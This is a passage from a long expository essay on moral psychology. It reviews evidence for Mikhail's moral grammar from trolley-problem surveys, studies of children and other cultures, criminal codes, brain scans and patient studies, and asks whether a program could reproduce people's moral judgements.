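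Some people may also represent the relevant distinction but lack the words for it, or not realise that the experimenter wants such an answer. Hauser and colleagues considered offering a list of principles to choose from, but argued that choosing the right one would not prove much, because people might just recognise a principle that fits what they have already said. This objection is reasonable, but it also means that a person's explanation, good or bad, cannot show directly how they reached a verdict.

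If people use unconscious rules about means and omissions, the rules may not be specific to morality. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between means and side effects and between acts and omissions also affect how people represent events with no moral content, and that these representations help to explain the moral judgements. This counts against a separate moral faculty, but not against the possibility that a program could reproduce the judgements.

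The range of cases is another limitation. May (2012), in *Moral judgments and intuitions*, considers it unclear whether findings about physical harm extend to subjects such as justice and care. But the pattern does not depend on killing. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* describes earlier work in which people distinguished cases like Bystander and Footbridge even when the harm was the loss of a job, income or property.

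### Hauser's misconduct

Hauser was an author of both the 2006 and 2007 papers. In 2010 Harvard found him responsible for eight counts of scientific misconduct, three of which involved published papers, and he resigned the following year. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that he had fabricated data in one study, manipulated results in several experiments, and misdescribed the methods of some studies.

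The federal findings concerned experiments on monkeys, including one on whether cotton-top tamarins could learn patterns of syllables, and did not include either of the papers on moral judgement. Being left out of the findings is not an independent check of the website data, so it is sensible to ask which conclusions would still be supported without those papers.

The difference between Bystander and Footbridge would still be well supported without Hauser's work. The 1998 experiments found it without him, and other teams have since used similar cases on a far larger scale. Daily Nous' *What Is Learned from 70,000 Responses to Trolley Scenarios?* describes one such survey, which covered 42 countries. Mikhail's loop data and research on other dilemmas also support the effect of using someone as a means.

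The evidence about explanations relies more on Hauser's papers. Mikhail and colleagues independently reported that people could not state the principles behind their judgements, but the figures of 30% and 32% come from papers Hauser co-wrote. His co-authors classified the explanations, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, the exact percentages deserve less confidence than the general finding that many people struggle to explain these judgements.

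### What people assume about intentions

Mikhail's model also assumes that people take an act's good effect to be its aim unless the story suggests otherwise. *Presumed Innocent?* (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018) tested this with a version of Bystander in which a man called Hank throws the switch. One group of participants learned nothing about Hank's motive, another learned that he wanted to save the people on the main track, and a third that he wanted to kill the man on the side track. All the participants then judged whether the act was permissible and chose between two explanations, that Hank did it to save the people or that he did it to kill the man.

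A second experiment reversed the numbers, so that throwing the switch saved one person and killed five. Participants in the first experiment might have inferred a good motive simply because throwing the switch saved more lives. After exclusions, the first experiment had 169 participants and the second had 165.

| What participants knew about the motive | Saves five, kills one: "to save" | Saves five, kills one: permissible | Saves one, kills five: "to save" | Saves one, kills five: permissible |
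|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 72% | 95% | 30% |
| He wanted to save | 98% | 78% | 98% | 35% |
| He wanted to kill | 33% | 49% | 18% | 18% |

People who knew nothing about the motive gave almost exactly the same answers as those who knew it was good, even when throwing the switch killed five people to save one. Most of them still thought the act was wrong in that case, which fits the condition of double effect that the good must outweigh the bad. A programmer therefore has some justification for making the program assume good intentions by default.

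The answers about bad motives fit the model less well. Mikhail's rules forbid Hank to throw the switch to kill the man, but 27 of the 55 people who read that version permitted it. Only 18 of the 55 thought that Hank was trying to save the five, so at least nine people permitted the act even though they believed he did it to kill the man. They may have been separating the act from the person's reasons, as Scanlon recommends.

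Participants also could not answer that Hank had both aims or that they didn't know, so the 98% figure may overstate their confidence. The question concerned only his final aim and did not test whether people distinguish means from side effects.

Levine and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 133 children aged about three to six. In the story, Sally puts up a gate that keeps a squirrel away from five children's cookies, but the squirrel then eats another child's cookie. When the story gave no motive, 66% of the children said that Sally did not make that child sad on purpose. The figure was 60% when they were told she meant to protect the five cookies, and 14% when they were told she meant to make the squirrel eat the one. The presumption seems to appear early, though the measure was less reliable than with adults, since 40% of the children who were told that Sally meant well still said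 she made the child sad on purpose. Levine and colleagues leave open whether children learn the presumption or are born with it.

### Testing the act trees themselves

Mikhail drew the trees for Bystander and Footbridge himself, so a fairer test is to find out how other people represent the acts. In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) developed a way to do this by asking people whether they would say that someone did one thing by doing another, or in order to do another. The answers are meant to show where each event belongs in the tree.

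In the first of six studies, the answers supported the trees that the researchers had proposed for two classic dilemmas, but also included some surprises. The researchers looked for explanations in the next three studies. In the fifth, they applied the method to a less familiar case, and in the sixth, they argued that the method describes people's representations better than a rival method does.

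Even if people have such trees in mind, the trees may not determine their verdicts. Other researchers have asked people "by" and "in order to" questions about dilemmas based on double effect, and the answers did not relate to moral judgements as supporters of moral grammar predict. Either these questions are a poor way to discover how people represent an act, or the representation matters less to the verdict than Mikhail thinks.

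People's choice of verbs seems related to their verdicts. De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues found in *Kill or die* that participants described the main trolley cases with different verbs, and that these differences matched how wrong they thought the acts were. The researchers hypothesise that verbs and moral judgements both depend on the same mental model of what someone did. But the correlation could also arise if people first decided that an act was wrong and then chose a harsher verb.

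Knobe, in *Action trees and moral judgment*, reports experiments suggesting that people's moral judgements change how they represent the act. Mikhail's model can accommodate some of this, because it marks effects as good or bad before it infers what the agent intends. A final verdict that also changed the tree representing the act would be harder to accommodate, since the rules are supposed to produce the verdict from a completed tree. A program that imitated people would then have to revise the tree after judging the act, and it would need a rule for when to stop revising.

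## Evidence from children, cultures and legal codes

Most of the people who judged Hauser's trolley cases online were American adults. A program that matched their judgements might match almost everyone's if people everywhere use the same rules, but otherwise it might match only theirs. Researchers have looked for the distinctions these adults drew in young children, in dozens of countries and in criminal law. They disagree about whether children learn the rules or are born with them.

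### What young children distinguish

In 1932 Piaget described telling children about two boys. One opens a door, not knowing there is a tray of cups behind it, and breaks fifteen of them. The other breaks one cup while trying to take some jam in secret. Younger children often thought the first boy was naughtier, and Piaget concluded that they judge by damage. But the stories differed in both damage and intention, so a child could notice both and still think that fifteen cups mattered more.

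Later experiments found that children use intention earlier than Piaget thought. *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* describes experiments with puppet shows, in which three- and four-year-olds tended to favour the well-meaning puppet when they said who was nicer or who deserved punishment. Intentions had a less consistent effect on which puppet they liked. Mikhail writes in *Universal moral grammar* that five- and six-year-olds excuse people who were mistaken about the facts, but not those who were mistaken about morality.

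Children also distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. In *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), the psychologist Elliot Turiel called a rule conventional if it depends on an authority or on local agreement, and moral if breaking it would be wrong anyway. A child may say that a teacher could allow pyjamas at school but could not make hitting all right. In 1981 Judith Smetana found that preschoolers already make this distinction.

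Cultures differ over which acts are morally wrong and which merely break with custom. Richard Shweder and colleagues found in the 1980s that Brahmans in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar thought it a very serious wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Most Americans would call that a matter of custom. But the Brahmans believed the son's behaviour could harm his father's soul, so they may have been applying an ordinary rule against harm to a different belief about what causes it.

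Fessler and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that adults condemned even clearly harmful acts less severely if the acts had happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approved of them. This weakens Turiel's distinction but does not refute it, because people can think an act is less bad and still think it is wrong.

### Infants and helpers

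Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007) looked for the beginnings of moral judgement in babies. They showed the babies a wooden shape with eyes trying to climb a hill, a second shape that pushed it up, and a third that pushed it down. When the babies could then reach for either the helper or the hinderer, all twelve six-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds chose the helper.

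A much larger study, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, did not find this preference. Lucca and colleagues repeated the experiment with hundreds of infants in 37 laboratories, and about half chose the helper, as they would by chance. They concluded that the preference in the hill experiment is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

The hill is only one of several tests for the preference. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used a story in which a puppet drops a ball and another puppet either returns it or takes it away. They tested 141 eleven-month-olds online in three experiments. The infants looked more at the helper when both puppets behaved consistently, but a single out-of-character act among five made the results unreliable. Woo and colleagues also report that combined analyses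 of earlier studies, including those that failed to find the preference, still show one overall.

Even a reliable preference for the helper would be weak evidence for a moral grammar. A baby who reaches for the helper may like the helper without judging that the hinderer did anything forbidden, and Mikhail's model is about judgements of what is forbidden.

### Trolley cases around the world

The largest trolley survey used Moral Machine, a website built to study the ethics of self-driving cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers in ten languages from 70,000 visitors, with at least 200 people from each country. Visitors saw Bystander, Footbridge and a loop case in which the man's body stops the trolley, and chose what the person in the story should do.

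Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in Bystander, 72% in the loop case and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. This is good evidence that something common to many cultures makes Footbridge seem worse. The gap between Bystander and the loop case is a better test of Mikhail's model, because physical contact can't explain it. That gap was small, but fairly similar across countries once the samples were large enough.

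The verdicts themselves fit the model less well. Mikhail's rules forbid the sacrifice in the loop case, but most people accepted it, as in Hauser's study. About half chose to push the man in Footbridge, which only 11% of Hauser's participants had called permissible. Awad and colleagues mention evidence that acceptance has risen over recent decades, reaching 45–60% among people born after 1990. Their sample was also unusual, since about a third were young, college-educated men, and everyone had chosen to visit the website.

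Countries also differed in how willing people were to sacrifice anyone, with visitors from China and Japan among the least willing and visitors from the United States among the most. Willingness was higher in countries with more relational mobility, where people can more easily form new relationships and leave old ones (correlations between 0.56 and 0.67). Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which is a bigger problem for someone who can't easily find new friends.

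If social pressure only makes people hide an unpopular opinion, it affects performance, and a model of competence should ignore it. But Awad and colleagues think it might also change what people believe. The explanation may not apply everywhere. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices in a farming population in Nicaragua, even though small-scale societies tend to be close-knit.

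Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries to repeat Greene and colleagues' 2009 experiments on bodily force. They grouped the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. The table shows how far the use of force lowered the acceptability of a sacrifice, on a scale from 1 to 9, and how strong the evidence was that force matters more when the harm is a means. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't.

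| Cluster | Drop in acceptability due to force | Bayes factor for force mattering more when harm is a means | The same, including people who knew trolley problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 9.4 | 3.1 million |
| Western | 0.59 | 150 billion | Over 10³⁰ |

People in all three clusters objected to bodily force, including in a second set of stories about a speedboat. The evidence that force and means interact was clear in the West but inconclusive in the East. In the South it depended on which participants were included. The strictest analysis excluded 80.6% of participants, most often because they already knew about trolley problems. Bago and colleagues had expected stronger effects in more collectivist cultures but found no strong association.

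A program for international use would therefore need to add bodily force to Mikhail's rules. At least for Western users, the effect of bodily force should probably depend on whether the harm is a means to an end.

### Intention in ten societies

Online surveys miss people who live in small communities with little contact with Western law. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

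Participants heard stories about someone who hit a person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. The stories varied in whether the act was deliberate or accidental, or in whether the person had a motive for it or a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment the person deserved and how the act would affect the person's reputation.

Across all ten societies, intention multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by about five. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, while the Himba of Namibia and the people of Yasawa, a Fijian island, showed no significant overall effect. Intention multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and by 7 for poisoning, but only by about 1.5 for the food taboo. Societies differed most over theft.

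Barrett and colleagues also tested possible excuses for hitting someone. Self-defence made the act seem much less bad in virtually every society. So did necessity, which they tested with a person who had to hit someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and mistakes of fact were good excuses in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. No society excused a man who sincerely believed that hitting weak people was good for them. Mikhail's five- and six-year-olds made no allowance for mistaken moral beliefs either.

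The excuses that people on Yasawa accepted are ones a witness could see, such as an attack or a fire, while insanity and mistakes are hidden in someone's mind. Some Pacific societies discourage speculation about other people's reasons, and Barrett and colleagues mention reports of this in Yasawa's region. The islanders may therefore understand intentions well but think it improper to base a judgement on them.

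A study in Madagascar supports this kind of explanation. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. The same people understand the role of intention in other offences, and even in incest, although this belief looks like indifference to it. Astuti and Bloch think that they are considering both who is to blame and what incest would do to society. A single rating of how bad an act is could combine the two.

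The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that Barrett's study had serious weaknesses in theory and method in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a 2016 blog post for Cognition and Culture. The samples were small, at about 32 people per society, so an effect that was not significant on Yasawa could still exist. But the differences between societies are too large to ignore, and they concern a feature on which Mikhail's definitions of battery depend.

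### Homicide in criminal codes

Legal codes state their rules openly, so nobody has to infer them from survey answers. Mikhail (2009) turned to comparative criminal law for this reason in *Is the Prohibition of Homicide Universal?*. Mikhail had already suggested in *Universal moral grammar* that prohibitions of murder and legal distinctions based on causation, intention and voluntary behaviour are universal or nearly so. That article also cites the legal scholar George Fletcher, who argued in 1998 that a few basic distinctions underlie all systems of criminal law, including those between offences and defences, intention and negligence, and self-defence and necessity.

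A universal ban on murder proves little by itself, because "murder" already means a killing that the law does not allow. Awad and colleagues point out that cultures disagree about which killings to allow, including what counts as self-defence or provocation and which crimes deserve execution. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that no society could last long without restricting violence, because people are easy to kill. That explanation requires no innate rules.

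Agreement on the finer distinctions would be more impressive, since a society could survive without separating intention from negligence. But modern codes are not independent of one another. Britain and France exported their laws to their colonies, and other countries copied foreign codes when they wrote their own. If two hundred codes include an insanity defence, it may have come from a handful of European ones. The interviews on Yasawa suggest that people can live under such a code without sharing all of its distinctions.

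### Could children learn the rules?

Mikhail's main argument for innateness, made in 2008 and again in 2022, is that children hear too little to learn the rules. Young children can distinguish deliberate harm from accidents, and moral rules from conventions. Adults seldom teach them these distinctions explicitly, and the experiments that asked people to explain their trolley judgements suggest that adults often can't state their own principles. If no learner could work out the rules from what children hear, children must start with something that guides them towards the right rules.

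As Martin notes, this argument depends on the earlier one for a moral grammar, because children can't acquire rules that adults don't have. It also depends on how much a good learner could pick up from ordinary experience. Nichols thinks they could pick up a great deal, and in *Rational Rules* (2021) he explains moral learning as a kind of Bayesian reasoning. The learner starts with some confidence in each possible rule and adjusts that confidence according to how well the rule predicts the examples.

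Suppose a child is considering two rules. The narrow rule forbids causing a certain harm, and the broad rule also forbids letting it happen. In this invented example, there are 20 ways to break the narrow rule and 60 ways to break the broad one. If examples of wrongdoing are drawn at random from whatever the true rule forbids, any particular example of causing harm has a 1 in 20 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 60 chance under the broad one. Three examples, all of someone causing harm, are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as likely under the narrow rule. Even a child who started out thinking the broad rule nine times as likely should now favour the narrow one by three to one.

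This shows how children could learn that acts are worse than omissions without being told. If they hear no examples about letting harm happen, that is evidence that the rules cover only acts. In 2016 Nichols and colleagues examined transcripts of parents talking to children and found that, as the explanation requires, the prohibitions were overwhelmingly about things the child does.

It is less clear that children could learn the difference between means and side effects in the same way. They rarely hear about deaths that save five people, but they see one child push another over to get a toy, and another knock someone over while running to get it. Nobody knows whether they see enough such cases to learn the distinction.

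The Bayesian learner also needs the concepts of causing, allowing and intending before it can compare rules that contain them. Nichols's account is therefore compatible with innate concepts, provided people also use them outside morality. It conflicts with Mikhail's view mainly over whether children need innate guidance specific to moral rules.

### Filling the gaps in a set of rules

Any list of rules leaves some acts out. Mikhail's model treats these acts as permitted, a principle called natural liberty. The opposite principle, residual prohibition, forbids any act that no rule permits.

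In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus proposed that people choose between these principles by considering how someone taught them the rules. A helpful teacher who knows the rules will describe them efficiently. If nearly everything is allowed, the quickest way to teach the rules is to list the few things that aren't, so a list of prohibitions suggests that the rest is permitted. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols reported that learners tend to infer natural liberty from prohibitions and residual prohibition from permissions.

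Mikhail and Nichols later worked together on this question. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) told 120 adults about a farm with four barns, where the mice had only two rules. These said that mice were allowed to visit, must not visit or must visit the red and yellow barns. The adults rated from 1 to 6 how far a visit to the green barn was permissible, forbidden or obligatory. The researchers asked 103 children aged four to six simpler versions of the questions.

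| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Adults: green barn permissible | Adults: forbidden | Adults: obligatory | Children: "okay" to go in | Children: "has to" go in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 1.9 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 11 of 34 | 9 of 34 |
| Must not | 5.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 25 of 35 | 13 of 35 |
| Must | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 10 of 33 | 7 of 33 |

Adults switched between the two principles depending on the rules they had read. Children leaned the same way, although their answer to the permission rules could have been due to chance, and mainly the older ones inferred liberty from prohibitions. When the rules were obligations, adults thought a mouse with two compulsory visits was probably free to make another, while most children thought it wasn't. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children enforce rules strictly or confuse what someone may do with what they can do. They also wonder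 whether adults in stricter cultures would answer more like the children.

The experiment shows that people can work out a principle for filling gaps from very little information. It doesn't show that they acquired natural liberty this way, since the adults had decades of experience with rules, and the rules in the experiment, which were about barns, were hardly moral ones. But it weakens the case that the principle is innate, because people gave it up when both rules were permissions.

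### One program or many

Where societies differ, a programmer might only need to change the program's input. *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* argues that people in past struggles over rights usually agreed that equals deserve equal treatment, but disagreed about who counted as equal. Similarly, a program given the Brahmans' beliefs about the dead could forbid the son's haircut under the same rule against harm that it applied in Chicago.

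Other differences seem to need adjustable settings. The programmer could keep the order of the trolley cases fixed and vary how much good is needed to justify a sacrifice, or keep self-defence as an excuse everywhere and vary how much intention matters. The same program could represent a society that ignored intention altogether by setting the weight of intention to zero.

If the rules are learned, programmers could instead write a program that learns as people do and give it the examples and instructions that children in a particular society receive. The mouse experiment suggests that such a program could reach opposite verdicts on the same act, depending on what it was taught. But the programmers would first need to know how children learn.

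A program with enough settings could match any set of answers, so settings become less informative as their number grows. In Barrett's results, one setting per society for the importance of intention would not be enough, because the effect of intention also varied with the offence. Separate settings for four offences in ten societies would make forty, and they could not predict judgements about a fifth offence. A better model would use a society's judgements about theft to predict how much intention matters there when someone poisons a well.

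## Brain evidence and the claim that emotion drives moral judgement

A programmer could represent a society's judgements about theft or poisoning with rules and a few adjustable numbers. According to several influential theories, this would leave out emotion, the main cause of people's judgements about right and wrong. If these theories are right, a program might need feelings, or a substitute for them, to match people's judgements.

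### How emotion might produce a verdict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* distinguishes the claim that emotions explain people's moral judgements from the claim that a moral judgement is itself an emotion or a similar attitude. On the second view, thinking that an act is wrong is less like believing a fact than like wanting to hit a computer that won't work.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt defends a version of the first claim. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt 2001) describes a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and both enjoy it. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention inbreeding or emotional damage, remember that the story rules these out, and often end up saying that they just know it's wrong. According to Haidt's social intuitionist model, a quick intuition, such as a flash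 of revulsion, usually causes the judgement, and reasoning comes later, mostly to persuade other people. In a 1993 study of offensive but harmless acts, such as eating a dead pet dog, Haidt and colleagues found that how much an act would bother people predicted their judgements better than whether they thought it did any harm.

Haidt's model conflicts with Mikhail's less than it seems to. Haidt calls intuition a kind of cognition and objects only to the idea that conscious reasoning usually produces moral judgements. He doesn't specify which features of a case trigger the intuition, but a moral grammar could.

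Greene's dual-process theory is more of a threat. According to the theory, an automatic emotional response makes people reject acts like the push in Footbridge, while a slower, controlled process weighs harms and benefits and favours saving more lives. Bystander arouses little emotion, so the controlled process determines the verdict. In a 2008 chapter, Greene describes an experiment in which people chose between identical items, tended to prefer those on the right, and then invented sensible reasons for their choice. If people explain their moral judgements in the same way, nobody can state the principle behind the Footbridge verdict because no such principle exists.

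Prinz defends the second claim. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, reconstructs his argument as saying that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, so moral judgements must consist of emotions. The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Even if every animal with a heart had kidneys, and every animal with kidneys had a heart, hearts would not be kidneys. But the two premises, if true, would be strong evidence of a close connection between emotions and moral judgement.

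In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), Nichols argues that moral judgement depends on both rules and feelings. An earthquake upsets people, but they don't call it wrong, because it breaks no rule. A rule against something that upsets nobody seems to be mere convention. In experiments published in 2002, Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in a glass of water before drinking it. They thought this was more serious than an ordinary breach of etiquette, and many said it would be wrong even if the host allowed it. A programmer could imitate this theory with a list of rules and a number for how upsetting each forbidden act is.

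### Brain scans and reaction times

Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, looked for the emotional response in the brain. They ran two experiments, each with nine students who judged 60 dilemmas in a scanner that tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. They classed a moral dilemma as personal if the act was likely to cause serious bodily harm to particular people and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat. Footbridge is personal under this definition, while Bystander and a case about keeping the money in a lost wallet are impersonal.

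Personal dilemmas produced more activity than impersonal ones in several brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in some areas linked to working memory. Participants also took longer to call a personal act appropriate than to call it inappropriate, as they might if they had to overcome an emotional response. They showed no such delay with impersonal dilemmas.

*The Neural Bases of Cognitive Conflict and Control in Moral Judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004) examined difficult personal dilemmas. In one of Greene's standard examples, a parent can smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing everyone, including the baby. Brain areas associated with abstract reasoning and self-control were more active during such dilemmas, and several frontal and parietal areas were more active when participants approved of the sacrifice.

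Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that these results only weakly support the idea of two competing processes. The 2001 scans compared kinds of dilemma and did not show that approving and disapproving use different brain areas. The areas also have many functions, and researchers now assign several of the "emotional" areas to a network that is active when the mind wanders, and perhaps when it holds detailed information. Activity there therefore doesn't establish that someone felt an emotion.

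The reaction-time evidence has also weakened. In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the delay came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone rejected the act, and that it disappeared when these were excluded. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (2009), Greene replied that the theory doesn't depend on dividing dilemmas into personal and impersonal ones, and that later studies supported it.

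One of those later studies, from 2008, gave participants a second task while they judged. This slowed approvals of the sacrifice but not rejections, as the theory predicts, though it did not make approvals less common. According to Quinlan and Cohen, a later study of more than 1,400 people found that neither a second task nor time pressure affected how often people approved. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for an immediate answer and then a considered one. In about 74% of the pairs of answers, both favoured the sacrifice, and in only 11% did the person change from rejecting it to approving it. Most people who approved on reflection had therefore approved from the start, which is hard to explain if approval depends on slow reasoning overcoming a fast emotion.

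### Mikhail's re-reading of the dilemmas

In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail applies legal categories to Greene's original dilemmas. Of the 25 personal ones, 22 describe purposeful battery, intentional homicide or both. Two more involve rape or sexual battery, and the last is a negligent failure to rescue. Only five of the 19 impersonal dilemmas involve battery, and the battery is purposeful in only one of those. The other 14 include fraud, tax evasion, theft and choices about environmental risks.

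On this reading, the scans compared violent wrongs with other kinds of case and did not compare moral theories. Violence upsets people more than insider trading does, but they may be upset because they have already recognised the act as battery or murder. If so, the unconscious appraisal produces the verdict, and the feeling is a response to it.

The first half of this argument is convincing. Greene's criteria for a personal dilemma, serious harm to a particular person through a new threat, come close to describing battery, so the experiment could hardly separate the two. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel found a related problem in 2008, when they asked five professional philosophers to classify the version of these dilemmas that Koenigs and colleagues had used with patients. The philosophers judged that fewer than half of the dilemmas, whether personal or impersonal, involved a choice between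 utilitarian and deontological options.

The second half needs more evidence, since someone could recognise a battery, feel horrified, and condemn the act out of horror. The scans would look the same in that case, so Mikhail's classification removes support for Greene's theory but doesn't show that Mikhail's own theory is right.

### Whether appraisal comes before feeling

If the appraisal produces the verdict and the feeling follows, brain scans might show that order. Greene's scans could not, because they took one image every two seconds and the analysis combined eight images around each answer, so it could not separate earlier from later events within those 16 seconds.

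Electrodes on the scalp can track much faster changes in brain activity. In 2012 Jean Decety and Stephanie Cacioppo showed people brief scenes of deliberate and accidental harm. Brain activity first differed between the two kinds of scene about 60 milliseconds after they appeared, in an area associated with understanding other people's intentions. It differed in the amygdala, which researchers associate with emotion, at about 120 milliseconds, and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex at about 180.

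This order fits Mikhail's account, but scalp recordings give only an imprecise location for activity inside the brain, and 60 milliseconds is very little time to understand an intention. The earliest difference could reflect something simpler about the pictures. The participants also watched short scenes, while someone judging Footbridge has to read several sentences and may begin to feel uneasy halfway through.

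Some appraisal must come before any feeling about a case, but it could be as crude as registering that one person is laying hands on another. The analysis of means and side effects could come later or not at all. Feelings could also make people reread the story and appraise it again. Mikhail therefore needs evidence that the appraisal that determines the verdict comes before the feeling, not just that some appraisal does.

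### Patients with reduced emotion

Studies of brain damage provide better evidence about causes. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead and above the eyes, helps generate emotions such as guilt and compassion. Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain (*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, 2007). The patients showed little guilt, embarrassment or empathy, but their intelligence was largely normal. The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

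Everyone judged 50 scenarios, including 21 personal dilemmas adapted from Greene's. In eight of these, which the researchers called low-conflict, virtually everyone in the comparison groups gave the same answer. One example was abandoning a baby to avoid having to look after it. The other 13, such as smothering a baby to save several people, were high-conflict. The table compares the patients' odds of approving of the act with those of each comparison group.

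| Scenarios | Compared with healthy people | Compared with people with other brain damage |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral and impersonal | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All personal | 2.8 times the odds | 3.3 times the odds |
| High-conflict personal | 4.7 times the odds | 5.4 times the odds |
| Low-conflict personal | Patients rejected every act | Patients rejected every act |

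If a healthy person had a 50% chance of approving of a high-conflict act, a patient with odds 4.7 times as high would have a chance of about 82%. These figures are imprecise because the study included only six patients. Hauser co-wrote the study, although the federal findings of misconduct did not cover it. The general result doesn't rest on this study alone, since *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar findings from other teams, including some about patients with traumatic brain injuries or a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

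The low-conflict cases are a problem for the theory that moral judgements consist of emotions. The patients condemned every act in these cases, even though healthy volunteers rated the acts as no less emotional than those in the high-conflict cases. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they knew, one against harming people and one for helping as many as possible. Both rules forbid abandoning the baby, but they conflict over smothering it, and settling that conflict may take emotion.

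The high-conflict cases are a problem for Mikhail. If the patients recognised smothering a baby as an intentional killing, and the appraisal produces the verdict, they should have judged it as other people do. But the damage may have affected the appraisal too. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that patients with ventromedial damage tend to judge acts by their outcomes, even when someone tried to cause harm and failed, or caused it by accident.

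A programmer could imitate the patients' judgements by deleting the two conditions about intention from Mikhail's principle of double effect. The program would still forbid abandoning a baby for convenience, because the harm outweighs the benefit, and it would still permit pulling the lever in Bystander. But it would now permit pushing the man in Footbridge, because five lives outweigh one. The patients answered in roughly this way, and the program would do so without any change in feeling.

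Researchers could test this explanation by asking patients what the parent does in order to save the others, and what happens as a result. If patients answered normally but still gave abnormal verdicts, a faulty appraisal of intention could not be the cause. That result would not prove that a lack of emotion was the cause, because the area may do more than generate emotion. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) describes a theory that the area combines emotional and other considerations into an overall judgement. Hu and Jiang themselves think it may regulate emotion.

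Reduced emotion is also too simple a description of these patients. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with this damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people, apparently out of anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a general change in emotional responsiveness can't explain both results. Koenigs and colleagues had suggested in their 2007 paper that both occur because the damage weakens concern for others and leaves frustration poorly controlled.

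McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in people with damage to the hippocampus, an area needed for memory and for imagining scenes. These patients approved of sacrifices less often than healthy people, and skin measurements showed that they were more emotionally aroused. This fits the idea that emotion pushes people towards rejecting harm. But the patients may also have had trouble imagining the people whom the sacrifice would save, in which case they were appraising a different situation from the one healthy people appraised.

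### Psychopathy and disgust

If emotion were necessary for moral judgement, psychopaths, who show little guilt or empathy, should judge abnormally. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair interviewed ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. The psychopaths did not distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, but they treated conventional rules as moral, and Blair suspected that they did this to look reformed.

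In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl made this strategy useless. They gave 109 offenders a list of acts, told them how many of the acts most people considered wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick those out. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others. A 2018 analysis of many studies found that psychopathy was only weakly related to moral judgement.

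Psychopaths have some emotions, so these studies can't show that a person without any could judge normally. The psychopaths may also have learned which acts other people condemn without caring themselves. But a program would only have to do the same, so their performance is encouraging for the programmer whichever explanation is right.

Disgust experiments test whether emotion alone is enough to produce a moral judgement. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". The participants judged wrongdoing more severely when the description contained their word. Some even condemned a student who chose interesting topics for discussion, though they couldn't say what he had done wrong. Later experiments induced disgust with unpleasant smells, dirty rooms and bitter drinks.

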